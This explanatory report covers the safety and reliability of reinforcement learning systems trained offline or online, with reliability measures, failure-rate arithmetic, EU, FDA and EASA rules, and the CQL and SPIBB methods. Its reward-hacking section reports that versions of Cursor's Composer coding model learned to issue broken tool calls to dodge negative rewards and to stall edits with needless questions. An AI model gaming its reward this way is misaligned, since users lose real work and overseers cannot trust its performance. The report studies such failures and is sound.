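# Safety and reliability requirements for reinforcement learning systems in offline and online use

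## How reinforcement learning systems are trained and put into use

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that the designers define, such as energy saved, minutes of video watched or trips completed. The system learns which actions earn reward from their results, including results that arrive hours later, without being told the correct action for each situation. Engineers have applied RL to board games, robots, cooling systems, ride-hailing and the tuning of language models.

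When a reinforcement learning system runs equipment or deals with people, its operators need it to keep harm within limits and continue to perform well. The difficulty depends a good deal on how the system learns. Some systems learn only before release, while others keep adjusting to the people or machines they act on, and the two kinds tend to fail in different ways.

### The parts of a system, in a building that needs cooling

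Large buildings often have a chiller plant, which cools water that circulates and absorbs heat from the rooms. Hand-written rules usually determine which machines run and how hard. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tried in place of those rules on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

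The state is a set of 50 readings that the controller receives every five minutes, such as water temperature, flow rate and which machines are on. An action is a list of 12 equipment settings, some of them target values and others on/off switches. The reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the energy the plant used in that step. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the state.

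What the learning procedure tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour away counts for about 89% of its value and a reward one day away for under 6%. A high $\gamma$ therefore favours policies that accept a cost now for a gain later. If the building has to stay below 24°C all day, chilling it at dawn uses energy early but may save more at noon. Weather and occupancy vary, so the aim is the highest *expected* return. (In practice Luo and colleagues dropped the discounting and predicted average power use over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers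 found that easier to understand.)

Their controller generates about 100,000 candidate actions that respect the equipment's fixed limits. A group of neural networks then predicts, for each candidate, the energy use and the readings on which the building managers have set limits. The controller discards candidates that seem likely to break a limit and usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. Sometimes it instead counts disagreement in a candidate's favour in order to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

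Exploration is needed even though the building already has months of records. The behaviour policy, the policy whose decisions produced those records, was a set of hand-written rules that made the same choices repeatedly, so the data held little information about what other choices would do. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on such data would often predict energy use from the state alone, regardless of the action. Such a model can fit the records well and still be useless for choosing between actions. Exploration can provide the missing information, but on live equipment each experiment has real consequences. Meta (2022) gives the example of a data centre, where one miscalculation could cut the power.

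### Where the data come from, and whether the policy changes

"Offline" and "online" can refer to where the learning data comes from, which may be stored records, a simulator or the real setting. They can also refer to whether the policy changes after release. Specialists differ on whether learning in a simulator counts as offline. Meta (2024) calls the simulator-based approach behind its cooling controller offline, since no trial touches the real plant. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count learning in a simulator as online, because the policy learns from the results of its own trial actions.

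The terms "offline" and "online" are more exact when they describe where the training data comes from. Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, with no new trials, while online learning uses the results of the system's own actions, simulated or real. Neither term specifies whether the policy keeps changing after release. A fixed policy does not change, whichever way it was trained, whereas learning in use means updating the policy from data gathered while the system operates.

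Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on records of a commercial data centre operating under its conventional controllers, then gave the policy control of the air-cooling units. Meta also trained its policy before giving it control, but used a physics-based model of its buildings. The training procedure started from past conditions, tried actions in the simulator, and kept the best pairs of condition and action as training data for the policy. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy set the supply airflow directly.

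Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, have used systems that learn while in operation. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) describes Lyft's matching system, which estimates drivers' future earnings in real time and improves as it runs. Lyft adopted it globally in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes DiDi's dispatching system, which learns from trip requests and driver assignments as they come in and needs no prior training on historical data.

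Periodic retraining on newly logged data falls between these approaches. Oralytics, a phone app described by Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, chooses when to prompt people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), its algorithm updated every Sunday, using the whole history of data from all participants. The trial enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024), so each person would have experienced about ten updates. The software company Cursor takes only about five hours to turn users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into reward signals, retrain the model, test it and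 release the new version.

| Source of the learning data | Does the policy change after release? | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records from earlier controllers | No | Air-cooling units in a commercial data centre (Zhan and colleagues) |
| A simulator | No | Supply airflow in data centres (Meta) |
| The real setting, logged and used in batches | At intervals, from hours to a week | Chiller plants (Luo and colleagues); dental-care prompts (Trella and colleagues); a coding model (Cursor) |
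| The real setting, as events arrive | Continuously | Matching drivers and riders at Lyft and DiDi |

The table classifies the first two systems by how they were trained. An operator can retrain either system's policy later, which would move that system to the third row. Other combinations are also possible, such as a controller that learns on a real plant for one summer and then stays fixed.

The chiller plants show how easily the two distinctions get mixed up. Their controller was retrained every day on stored data, but the newest data came from its own decisions the day before, including exploratory ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the controller as trained offline, on the grounds that exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe. That is correct in the sense that each retraining used stored data, but Luo and colleagues themselves describe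 the process as a form of policy iteration (evaluating a policy, improving it, and repeating) carried out directly on the real system. A reader who took "trained offline" to mean that no experiments were run on the building would underestimate the risk.

The uses in the table also differ in scale. Lyft's system runs across a whole company, whereas the chiller work, according to the economics survey, consists of two live field experiments with no lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that in learned cooling more broadly, algorithms have become more sophisticated faster than evidence from deployment has accumulated.

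### Safety and reliability

A system is safe, in the sense that matters for these requirements, if the harm it causes stays within stated limits. The reward alone does not guarantee this. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual mathematical form, which adds a second quantity, the cost, and caps it:

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \xi$$

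$V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, $V_c^{\pi}$ is its expected total cost, and $\xi$ is the highest expected total cost the designers allow. In a building, the cost might be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds its permitted temperature, added up hour by hour.

If the limit applies only to an average, it can still allow severe violations. Suppose the rule permits an average of one degree-hour of overheating per day. Ignoring discounting, 99 days without overheating and one day with a room ten degrees too hot for ten hours would satisfy it. A stricter form requires the cost to stay below the threshold at every step, with probability one. Wachi and colleagues note that some researchers demand this even while the system is still learning, for uses such as medical treatment and planetary exploration.

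Reliability is how consistently a system performs over time, across different conditions, and from one run to the next. Two training runs with the same method can produce noticeably different policies because training usually involves random choices. A system can be reliable without being safe. For example, a controller could save exactly 10% of the energy every day of the year by letting the clinic exceed its temperature limit every afternoon.

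The opposite case is closer to what happened in the real buildings. In three-month tests, Luo and colleagues measured average energy savings of 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Savings were larger in cool weather with light demand and smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, probably because the controller has fewer options when machines are near full capacity. The controller respected the limits on temperatures and other readings most of the time, at about the same rate as the hand-written rules. This is weaker than a strict guarantee, though some of the breaches came from limits that people had set too tightly. Even a controller that met every limit, and was therefore safe, could have equally uneven savings, and an owner who had budgeted for 13% in hot weather would have reason to call it unreliable.

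### How the risks of offline and online learning differ

The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues for a standing document on each system's design choices and traces the risks of RL to three kinds of feedback. The simplest is control feedback, in which a system's actions respond to its surroundings while the rule for choosing them stays the same. The paper's example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads the temperature again. Every policy in use has control feedback, whether or not the policy is fixed.

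Behavioural feedback changes the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A smart thermostat might use a record of how steady the temperature has been to adjust how quickly it turns the furnace on. This trial and error allows a system to improve where nobody could write good rules by hand, but it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what the system does. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a recommender learns to offer more violent extremist videos to a person who watches them.

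Exogenous feedback comes from changes that the system causes in the wider world. If smart thermostats become common, people may come to expect a different level of comfort, and a whole town's electricity demand may change. The designers modelled neither effect, so both appear as drift in the system's environment.

Such drift is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise when the policy is in use. Much distribution shift is unrelated to the policy. In the chiller plants, dirt and mineral deposits reduced the machines' efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature sensors gradually lost calibration, and their readings jumped when a technician corrected them.

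Reward hacking, a different sort of failure, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It arises because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. A system controlling a chiller plant would get the best possible energy reward by switching the plant off, and only the separate limits prevent this. Less obvious cases occur in live products. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, versions of Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken tool calls (faulty requests to other software) because this avoided negative rewards, and to delay edits by asking needless questions.

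Gilbert and colleagues use these ideas to compare offline and online learning. Offline learning removes behavioural feedback. A policy that cannot run its own trials has fewer chances to find a loophole in the reward, and the fixed dataset gives some indication of how far any reward hacking could go. However, the policy cannot adjust when conditions no longer match the data, so drift and exogenous feedback become the larger concerns. Online learning in the real setting can adapt, but its errors affect real people or equipment. The severity of those errors depends on the application. A badly timed reminder to brush one's teeth is a nuisance, while a badly chosen chiller setting may overheat a clinic.

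The comparison seems right, with two qualifications. The first is that offline learning can still go wrong, even though it leaves less room for reward hacking. It can badly overestimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in the records, and then favour those actions (Zhan et al.). As in reward hacking, the policy pursues gains that aren't real, but the flaw it exploits is in the value estimate instead of the reward. Offline learning methods exist largely to limit this problem.

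The second is that Gilbert and colleagues mostly compare two extremes, a policy learned once from a single batch of data and a policy that updates constantly. A policy trained in a simulator and then fixed fits neither description. Its mistakes during training hurt nobody, but trial and error in the simulator gives it many chances to find loopholes, and after release it is as exposed to drift as any other fixed policy.

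Periodic retraining is also a mixed case. Gilbert and colleagues warn that repeating a procedure designed for static data can produce dynamics that are hard to manage. In their example, a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail at first predicts clicks well. Once a recommender acts on this, makers of poor videos add famous faces to their thumbnails, the link weakens, and the next round of training uses data that the previous round helped to distort.

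## What a deployed system is required to do

Some requirements on a deployed system come from the setting it works in, and others come from regulators. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that hold RL back from production use, and notes that in many applications respecting safety can matter much more than maximising returns. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested two leading algorithms of the time against most of the nine, using simulations of a cart that balances a pole and of two-legged, four-legged and humanoid walkers.

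Five of the difficulties bear directly on safety: scarce data, delays, constraints, partial observation and unclear rewards. The other four are very large sets of readings and possible actions, the need to respond quickly, learning from old logs, and giving operators explanations they can follow.

### Demands that come from the setting

Real systems are usually slow, fragile or expensive to run, and often only one exists, so a developer cannot train on hundreds of copies in parallel as researchers do with simulators. Seeing the result of one decision may take hours in a factory and months in healthcare. The system can rarely be allowed to try very different actions, so the data are narrow as well as scarce. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave each algorithm 30,000 episodes (complete attempts) on every task, which would take 82 years to collect from a building that supplied one episode a day.

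They scored each algorithm on how much return it lost before reaching the level of the best final policy, and on how often it fell below that level afterwards. Both scores matter to the operator of a system that learns in use. A developer who trains a system from records or in a simulator can mostly ignore the first score.

Delays can come from vehicle brakes that respond late, feedback on a recommendation that takes weeks to arrive, or safety checks on a proposed action. Both algorithms got worse as delays grew. Delays of up to 20 steps in readings or actions hurt performance, but on most tasks rewards had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance dropped much. The learning procedure can still credit a late reward to the right action, whereas a late reading makes the controller respond to a situation that has already passed. Once a policy is fixed, it no longer uses rewards, so only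 delays in sensing and acting affect it.

Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings under bad control, and the limits that prevent this have to hold during exploration as well as afterwards. Old logs are a poor teacher here. They rarely contain violations, so a policy that learns from them sees few examples of what it must avoid. Operators also take many limits for granted and never write them down. In the cart tests, breaches clustered at particular moments of the swing, so an average over the whole episode would hide when the danger arises. (The learner in those tests ignored the limits. Constrained optimisation, which builds them into the learning, is one remedy.)

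A controller seldom observes everything that matters. It may have no reading for motor wear, build-up in a pipe or the mood of a person scrolling through videos. These hidden factors appear in the policy's data as noise, slow drift or unexplained differences between machines of the same model. One such factor was the dirt that reduced the chillers' efficiency in the building trials. Developers often give the policy recent history as well as current readings so that it can infer some of what the sensors miss.

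Unclear rewards are a problem because operators usually have several aims. A robot's owner wants speed, low energy use and little wear. A video service wants engagement and revenue but also variety and fairness, and a doctor weighs an aggressive treatment against the patient's reaction to it. Training does not teach the policy to protect an aim that the reward leaves out, so operators need to keep measuring each aim separately after release, even when the reward is high.

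When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined several challenges in one task, even mild versions made both algorithms they tested fail quickly. The algorithms are now old and the machines were simulated, so the scores are a poor guide to what current methods can do. The requirements are much less out of date because they come from the settings in which systems are deployed.

### How to measure reliability

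*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of reliability measures that researchers still use. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on them to study how the choice of reward affects the reliability of training.

Performance can vary in three places. It can swing up and down within one training run. It can differ between runs of the same method. And a fixed policy can do well on one occasion and badly on the next. In each place Chan and colleagues measure both dispersion and risk. Dispersion is the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which shows how spread out the middle half of the results is. Risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst part of the distribution:

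$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le x_\alpha\right]$$

Here $X$ is the performance, $\alpha$ is the fraction of results that counts as "worst", and $x_\alpha$ is the cutoff for that fraction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 results, CVaR is the average of the worst two.

Suppose that two fixed cooling controllers each run for 20 test days, with these energy savings:

| Controller | Savings on the 20 days | Average | IQR | CVaR (worst 10%) |
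|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% on six days, 10% on eight, 13% on six | 10% | 6 points | 7% |
| B | 12% on eighteen days, −8% on two | 10% | 0 points | −8% |

A and B have equal averages. Judged by IQR alone, B looks perfectly consistent because its two bad days fall outside the middle half, but CVaR reflects them. A is the better choice for an owner who can accept uneven savings but not days of waste.

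Chan and colleagues also use CVaR to measure variation within a training run, applying it to the drop from one evaluation to the next and to the drop from the best level reached so far. The second measure can detect a decline too gradual to stand out between consecutive evaluations.

Chan and colleagues then compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 trials of each finished policy. The two with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on both measures for fixed policies. Their medians were similar, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. On 60 Atari games, an algorithm with a clearly better median was less reliable than a rival on many measures. These results come from games and simulators, and the researchers found that the pattern could change from task to task. The results still show that a good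 average, or good reliability of one sort, is weak evidence for reliability of another sort.

Which reliability measures matter to users depends on whether the system stops learning before deployment. If the policy is fixed, swings in performance during training take up the developer's computing time, but the developer can release the best of several runs, and users experience only the variation of the finished policy. If the system learns in use, users experience the swings during training, and there is usually only one run. Periodic retraining also exposes users to some variation between runs.

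### What a failure rate costs to demonstrate

An owner might go further and demand a number, for instance that a serious failure, such as a clinic without cooling, happen on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. Let $p$ be the true chance of failure in one trial. If $n$ trials are independent, the chance that all of them go well is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

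$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system's true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, it would complete $n$ trials without a failure less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate after $n$ trials with no failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with this confidence therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

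With one trial a day, a single building would again need 82 years. A company with 1,000 similar buildings could collect the trials in a month, although a heatwave affecting all of them at once would make the trials far from independent. Counting each five-minute step as a trial would reduce the time to 104 days for 30,000 steps, but it would also make the requirement much weaker, because one failure in 10,000 steps is one every 35 days. Consecutive steps are not independent either, since one hot afternoon fills dozens of them. A simulator can run the trials quickly, but the bound then applies to the simulated building and does not account for errors in the simulator.

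The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. After an update, the clean trials are from a policy that is no longer in use. The dental-care app from the previous section updated its policy every week in a trial with 79 participants. Even if all of them were enrolled at once, a week would provide only 553 person-days. If each person-day were an independent trial and none went wrong, the bound for that week's policy would be about 1 in 180.

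Trials of the old policy can still provide evidence about the new one. If both policies would make the same decisions throughout a trial, the outcome would be the same. The new failure rate can therefore exceed the old one by at most the share of trials in which some decision differs. If that share is 1%, the earlier trials alone cannot rule out an added risk of 1%, which is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000. About 300 failure-free trials that each contain a changed decision would reduce the possible added risk to that limit.

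This works best when engineers can set up those 300 trials deliberately, because waiting for them to occur naturally would again take about 30,000 trials. It also suits on/off choices better than continuous settings, because updating a neural network tends to shift nearly all its outputs slightly. With continuous settings, almost every trial would therefore count as changed, unless the developer can show separately that small shifts are harmless.

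A developer could instead test the whole updating procedure, counting each complete period of learning and use as one trial. For a system that keeps learning, this is closer to what the owner wants to know. But the trials are longer and fewer, and the result applies to future updates only if they resemble the ones in the test.

### What law and guidance require

Regulators in Europe and the United States have mostly handled updates by having developers plan them in advance. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt after deployment, so it can apply to both a fixed policy and one that learns in use (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The most relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their purpose rather than how they learn. These include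 some medical devices and safety components of critical infrastructure. A controller that only saves energy in an office block would probably not be included.

Where a system learns can still affect whether the Act applies before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Learning from records or in a simulator should therefore be exempt, but exploratory trials on a live plant probably would not be.

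Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical failure rate. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The video recommender had roughly this kind of loop, since it learned from thumbnails that its own choices had distorted, but a video recommender would not usually count as high-risk.

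That duty covers only part of the feedback problem, because it applies only to systems that continue to learn, and a fixed policy can also change how people around it behave. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the duty applies to a policy that its provider retrains every week from logged data.

Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

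A provider of an RL system can state how often the policy will update, from what data, and which tests each version must pass, but it cannot state which policy will result, because the system has to learn that policy. The reference to performance suggests that a plan must state the range within which performance may move, but the Act does not settle how wide that range can be. A narrow range would bring back much of the testing burden described above, while a wide one would make the first assessment less informative.

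Providers must also run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for immediate correction. This applies to fixed policies too, which arguably need monitoring as much as policies that keep learning, because they are exposed to drift.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Some details may still change for these products, because the European Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent product rules can limit the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15.

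The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, is not binding, but it rests on a statute that allows the agency to approve them.

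The guidance allows both automatic and manual changes, and allows devices to adapt differently at different sites, so it does not exclude learning in use. But the FDA wants the planned changes to be few, specific, and testable. Retraining a device on new patients' data and releasing it after it passes a set test fits these conditions easily. A policy that changes after every patient fits much less well, because each version would need to pass its test before the next patient arrives.

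Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to aviation, and most requirements will come from aviation-specific rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal for these rules in November 2025, which is still a draft. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

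In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), which extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. The paper is draft guidance and creates no obligations. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of its opening chapters, quotes EASA's caution that the text is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

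*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes existing standards as insufficient for AI because conventional aviation software starts from written requirements, whereas a learned model starts from data. Going by a summary of the paper, its framework moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the training data and scenarios, which developers have to show are correct, complete and representative. They also have to show that the model copes with situations it did not meet in training, and declare the operating conditions the system can handle. Scrutiny increases with the damage a failure could do. For an RL policy trained in a simulator, the choice of simulated scenarios would presumably become part of the safety evidence.

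A developer can train a policy by RL and then freeze it, so including RL does not settle whether an aircraft system may keep learning in operation. EASA's announcement of the paper leaves the question open, as does the overview that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The overview does call for configuration control, which involves tracking exactly which version is in service, and for ways to detect drift and declining performance after deployment. A frozen policy can meet both demands with established methods, but configuration control would be much harder for a policy that updated itself in flight, because the version in service would keep changing.

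## The case for fixing the policy before release

A frozen policy appeals to engineers who certify systems mainly because the tested version stays in service, unchanged, until someone decides to replace it.

Researchers in offline learning start from a different concern, which is who bears the consequences of the learner's mistakes. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue that real-world trials can be costly and dangerous, whereas a developer only has to collect a dataset once. Similarly, Meta says it trains its cooling policy away from the plant because a policy learned online could breach service requirements or let the servers overheat.

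A bad update could also do harm for a long time before anyone noticed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that many systems run on large numbers of devices that nobody can patch quickly, and that the outcome of a decision in crop management or a clinical test may take years to appear. The paper therefore calls for evidence that a new policy is at least as good as the old one before release.

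All of this holds only if a developer can learn a good policy from records or a simulator, and the obvious way to learn one from records often fails.

### Why learning from records goes wrong

Many RL methods learn a Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

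$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including actions that nobody tried there. A neural network will produce a number for those actions too, but only as a guess based on other actions.

Suppose a server room's fans can run at normal speed (A) or very slowly (B). The records contain many examples of A but none of B. The Q-function correctly values A at 10. B would overheat the room and is worth only 2, but slower fans used less energy in the rest of the records, so the Q-function extrapolates and values B at 12.

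1. The learner compares 10 with 12, and the policy switches to B.
2. The learner then uses the 12 to update the state before this one. If that step earned a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Each state that leads to this one now looks too good as well.
3. No record of B exists to contradict the estimate, so more training on the same data does not remove the error.

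An online learner would try B once, overheat the room, get a result near 2 and correct itself. An offline learner doesn't overheat the room during training, but it also can't correct itself this way, so the room may overheat after release.

This can happen even when the network's guesses are right on average. Suppose B is worth 10, the same as A, and the network's guess for B is 7 or 13 with equal chance. The learner takes the larger of 10 and the guess, which is 10 half the time and 13 the other half, so it expects 11.5 on average. With ten such unseen actions, the learner has a more than 99.9% chance of overrating at least one. The chiller controller described earlier chose among about 100,000 candidate actions, so its penalty for disagreement between networks seems necessary.

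### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues, who include the offline-learning researcher Sergey Levine, change what the Q-function is trained to do. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of records, $\pi$ is the policy being learned and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The squared term is the ordinary training loss, which pulls each value estimate towards its target $y$, computed here with the actions $\pi$ would take next. The term in large brackets lowers the estimated values of actions that $\pi$ favours and raises those of actions in the records. These effects cancel where the two policies agree, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

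If the Q-function is a simple table with a separate entry for each state and action, the minimum of one update has an exact form:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

In the server room example, suppose that B makes up 20% of the records for this state and that a lucky run of cool days has left its target at 12. The new policy would pick B 80% of the time.

| | True value | Ordinary estimate | CQL, α = 2 | CQL, α = 4 |
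|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (normal fans) | 10 | 10 | 11.5 | 13 |
| B (slow fans) | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| New policy (80% B) | 3.6 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

With either setting A now scores higher than B, so the next version of the policy moves back towards A.

CQL gives a lower bound on the value of the policy in each recorded state, but not on the value of each action. In the last column, the new policy's average value, 2.6, is below the true 3.6, even though the entry for A is above its true value. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a version without the second push, which gives a lower bound for every action but underestimates by more.

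With $\alpha$ = 2 the average is 7.1, still much too high. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the errors from limited data, so more data allow a smaller $\alpha$. The proofs also assume that every action has some chance of appearing in the records for each state, and that the learned policy changes slowly between updates. They don't cover actions that the behaviour policy never takes, though in practice the penalty still lowers the estimated values of those actions.

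The usual implementation replaces the first average with $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth approximation of the highest action value in that state. The learner then doesn't have to finish a policy before penalising it, and the implementation adds only about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on simulated robot tasks where an expert scores about 100. When the records mixed expert and random behaviour, CQL scored 91 on a two-legged walker, while no earlier method scored above 3. When a single policy had produced the records, CQL did little or no better than earlier methods. When trained on human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks, it beat plain imitation but still scored below 10 on three of the four tasks. A follow-up paper, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that CQL's performance falls as random behaviour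 makes up more of the records, presumably because the method ties the policy to whatever behaviour they contain.

CQL's conservatism also applies only to actions. Training never evaluates states outside the records, so those states cause no problems until release, when the policy may steer the system into them.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues pursue the same goal more directly. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), assumes the developer has access to the behaviour policy, which they call the baseline. The developer counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records and sets a threshold, $N$. For any pair seen fewer than $N$ times, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline did. It can change its other choices freely.

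Suppose that in some state the old policy ran the fans normally 60% of the time, slowly 30% and not at all 10%, and that the records contain these choices 50, 40 and 3 times. With $N$ = 10, "not at all" stays at 10%, and the other 90% goes to whichever of the two well-recorded settings has the higher estimated value. A variant lets the new policy take a rarely seen action less often than before, but never more often. The variant has no proof of safety, although it was safer than the original method in most of the experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced the hard cut-off with a softer rule, which improved both average performance and safety at $N$ = 10.

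For the strict rule, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the new policy's return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{(estimated improvement)}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is how much better the new policy looks in a model built from the records.

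The bound is extremely loose. The smallest test used a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With these values, 95% confidence and $N = 10$, the bound's first term is about 181, although no return on this task can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each state-action pair. So the theorem explains why the rule should help, but a developer who uses a threshold of 10 is relying on experiments.

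Experiments with SPIBB are fairly encouraging. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials, each training on a newly generated random dataset, and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that a big dataset still held only one or two examples of them, and ordinary learning relied too heavily on those examples. The worst SPIBB policies mostly did at least as well as the old one, with slight exceptions for low thresholds on very small datasets.

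SPIBB's advantage over ordinary learning depends on how good the starting policy is. In randomly generated problems with a poor starting policy, ordinary learning was safe and performed better, while SPIBB kept repeating the starting policy's poor choices for longer than necessary. With a very good starting policy, only the SPIBB methods remained safe.

Exact counting stops working when readings are continuous, because no state ever repeats. For a simulated helicopter, the team instead counted nearby states, weighted by distance. Ordinary deep Q-learning produced a policy that was worse on average than the old one. The SPIBB version improved the average at every threshold from 1 up, and the worst 10% of results at thresholds from 8 up. The proof doesn't cover the choice of which states count as "nearby", which was easy for a helicopter's position and speed but would be harder for the hundred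 or so readings in a server room.

### Adding safety limits

Both methods protect the return. If the old policy overheated the clinic twice a week, a policy that never earns less than the old one could do the same. Offline learning with safety constraints therefore needs a cost for each recorded step, and usually a second Q-function that predicts the total cost to come. A common approach turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

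$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - \xi)$$

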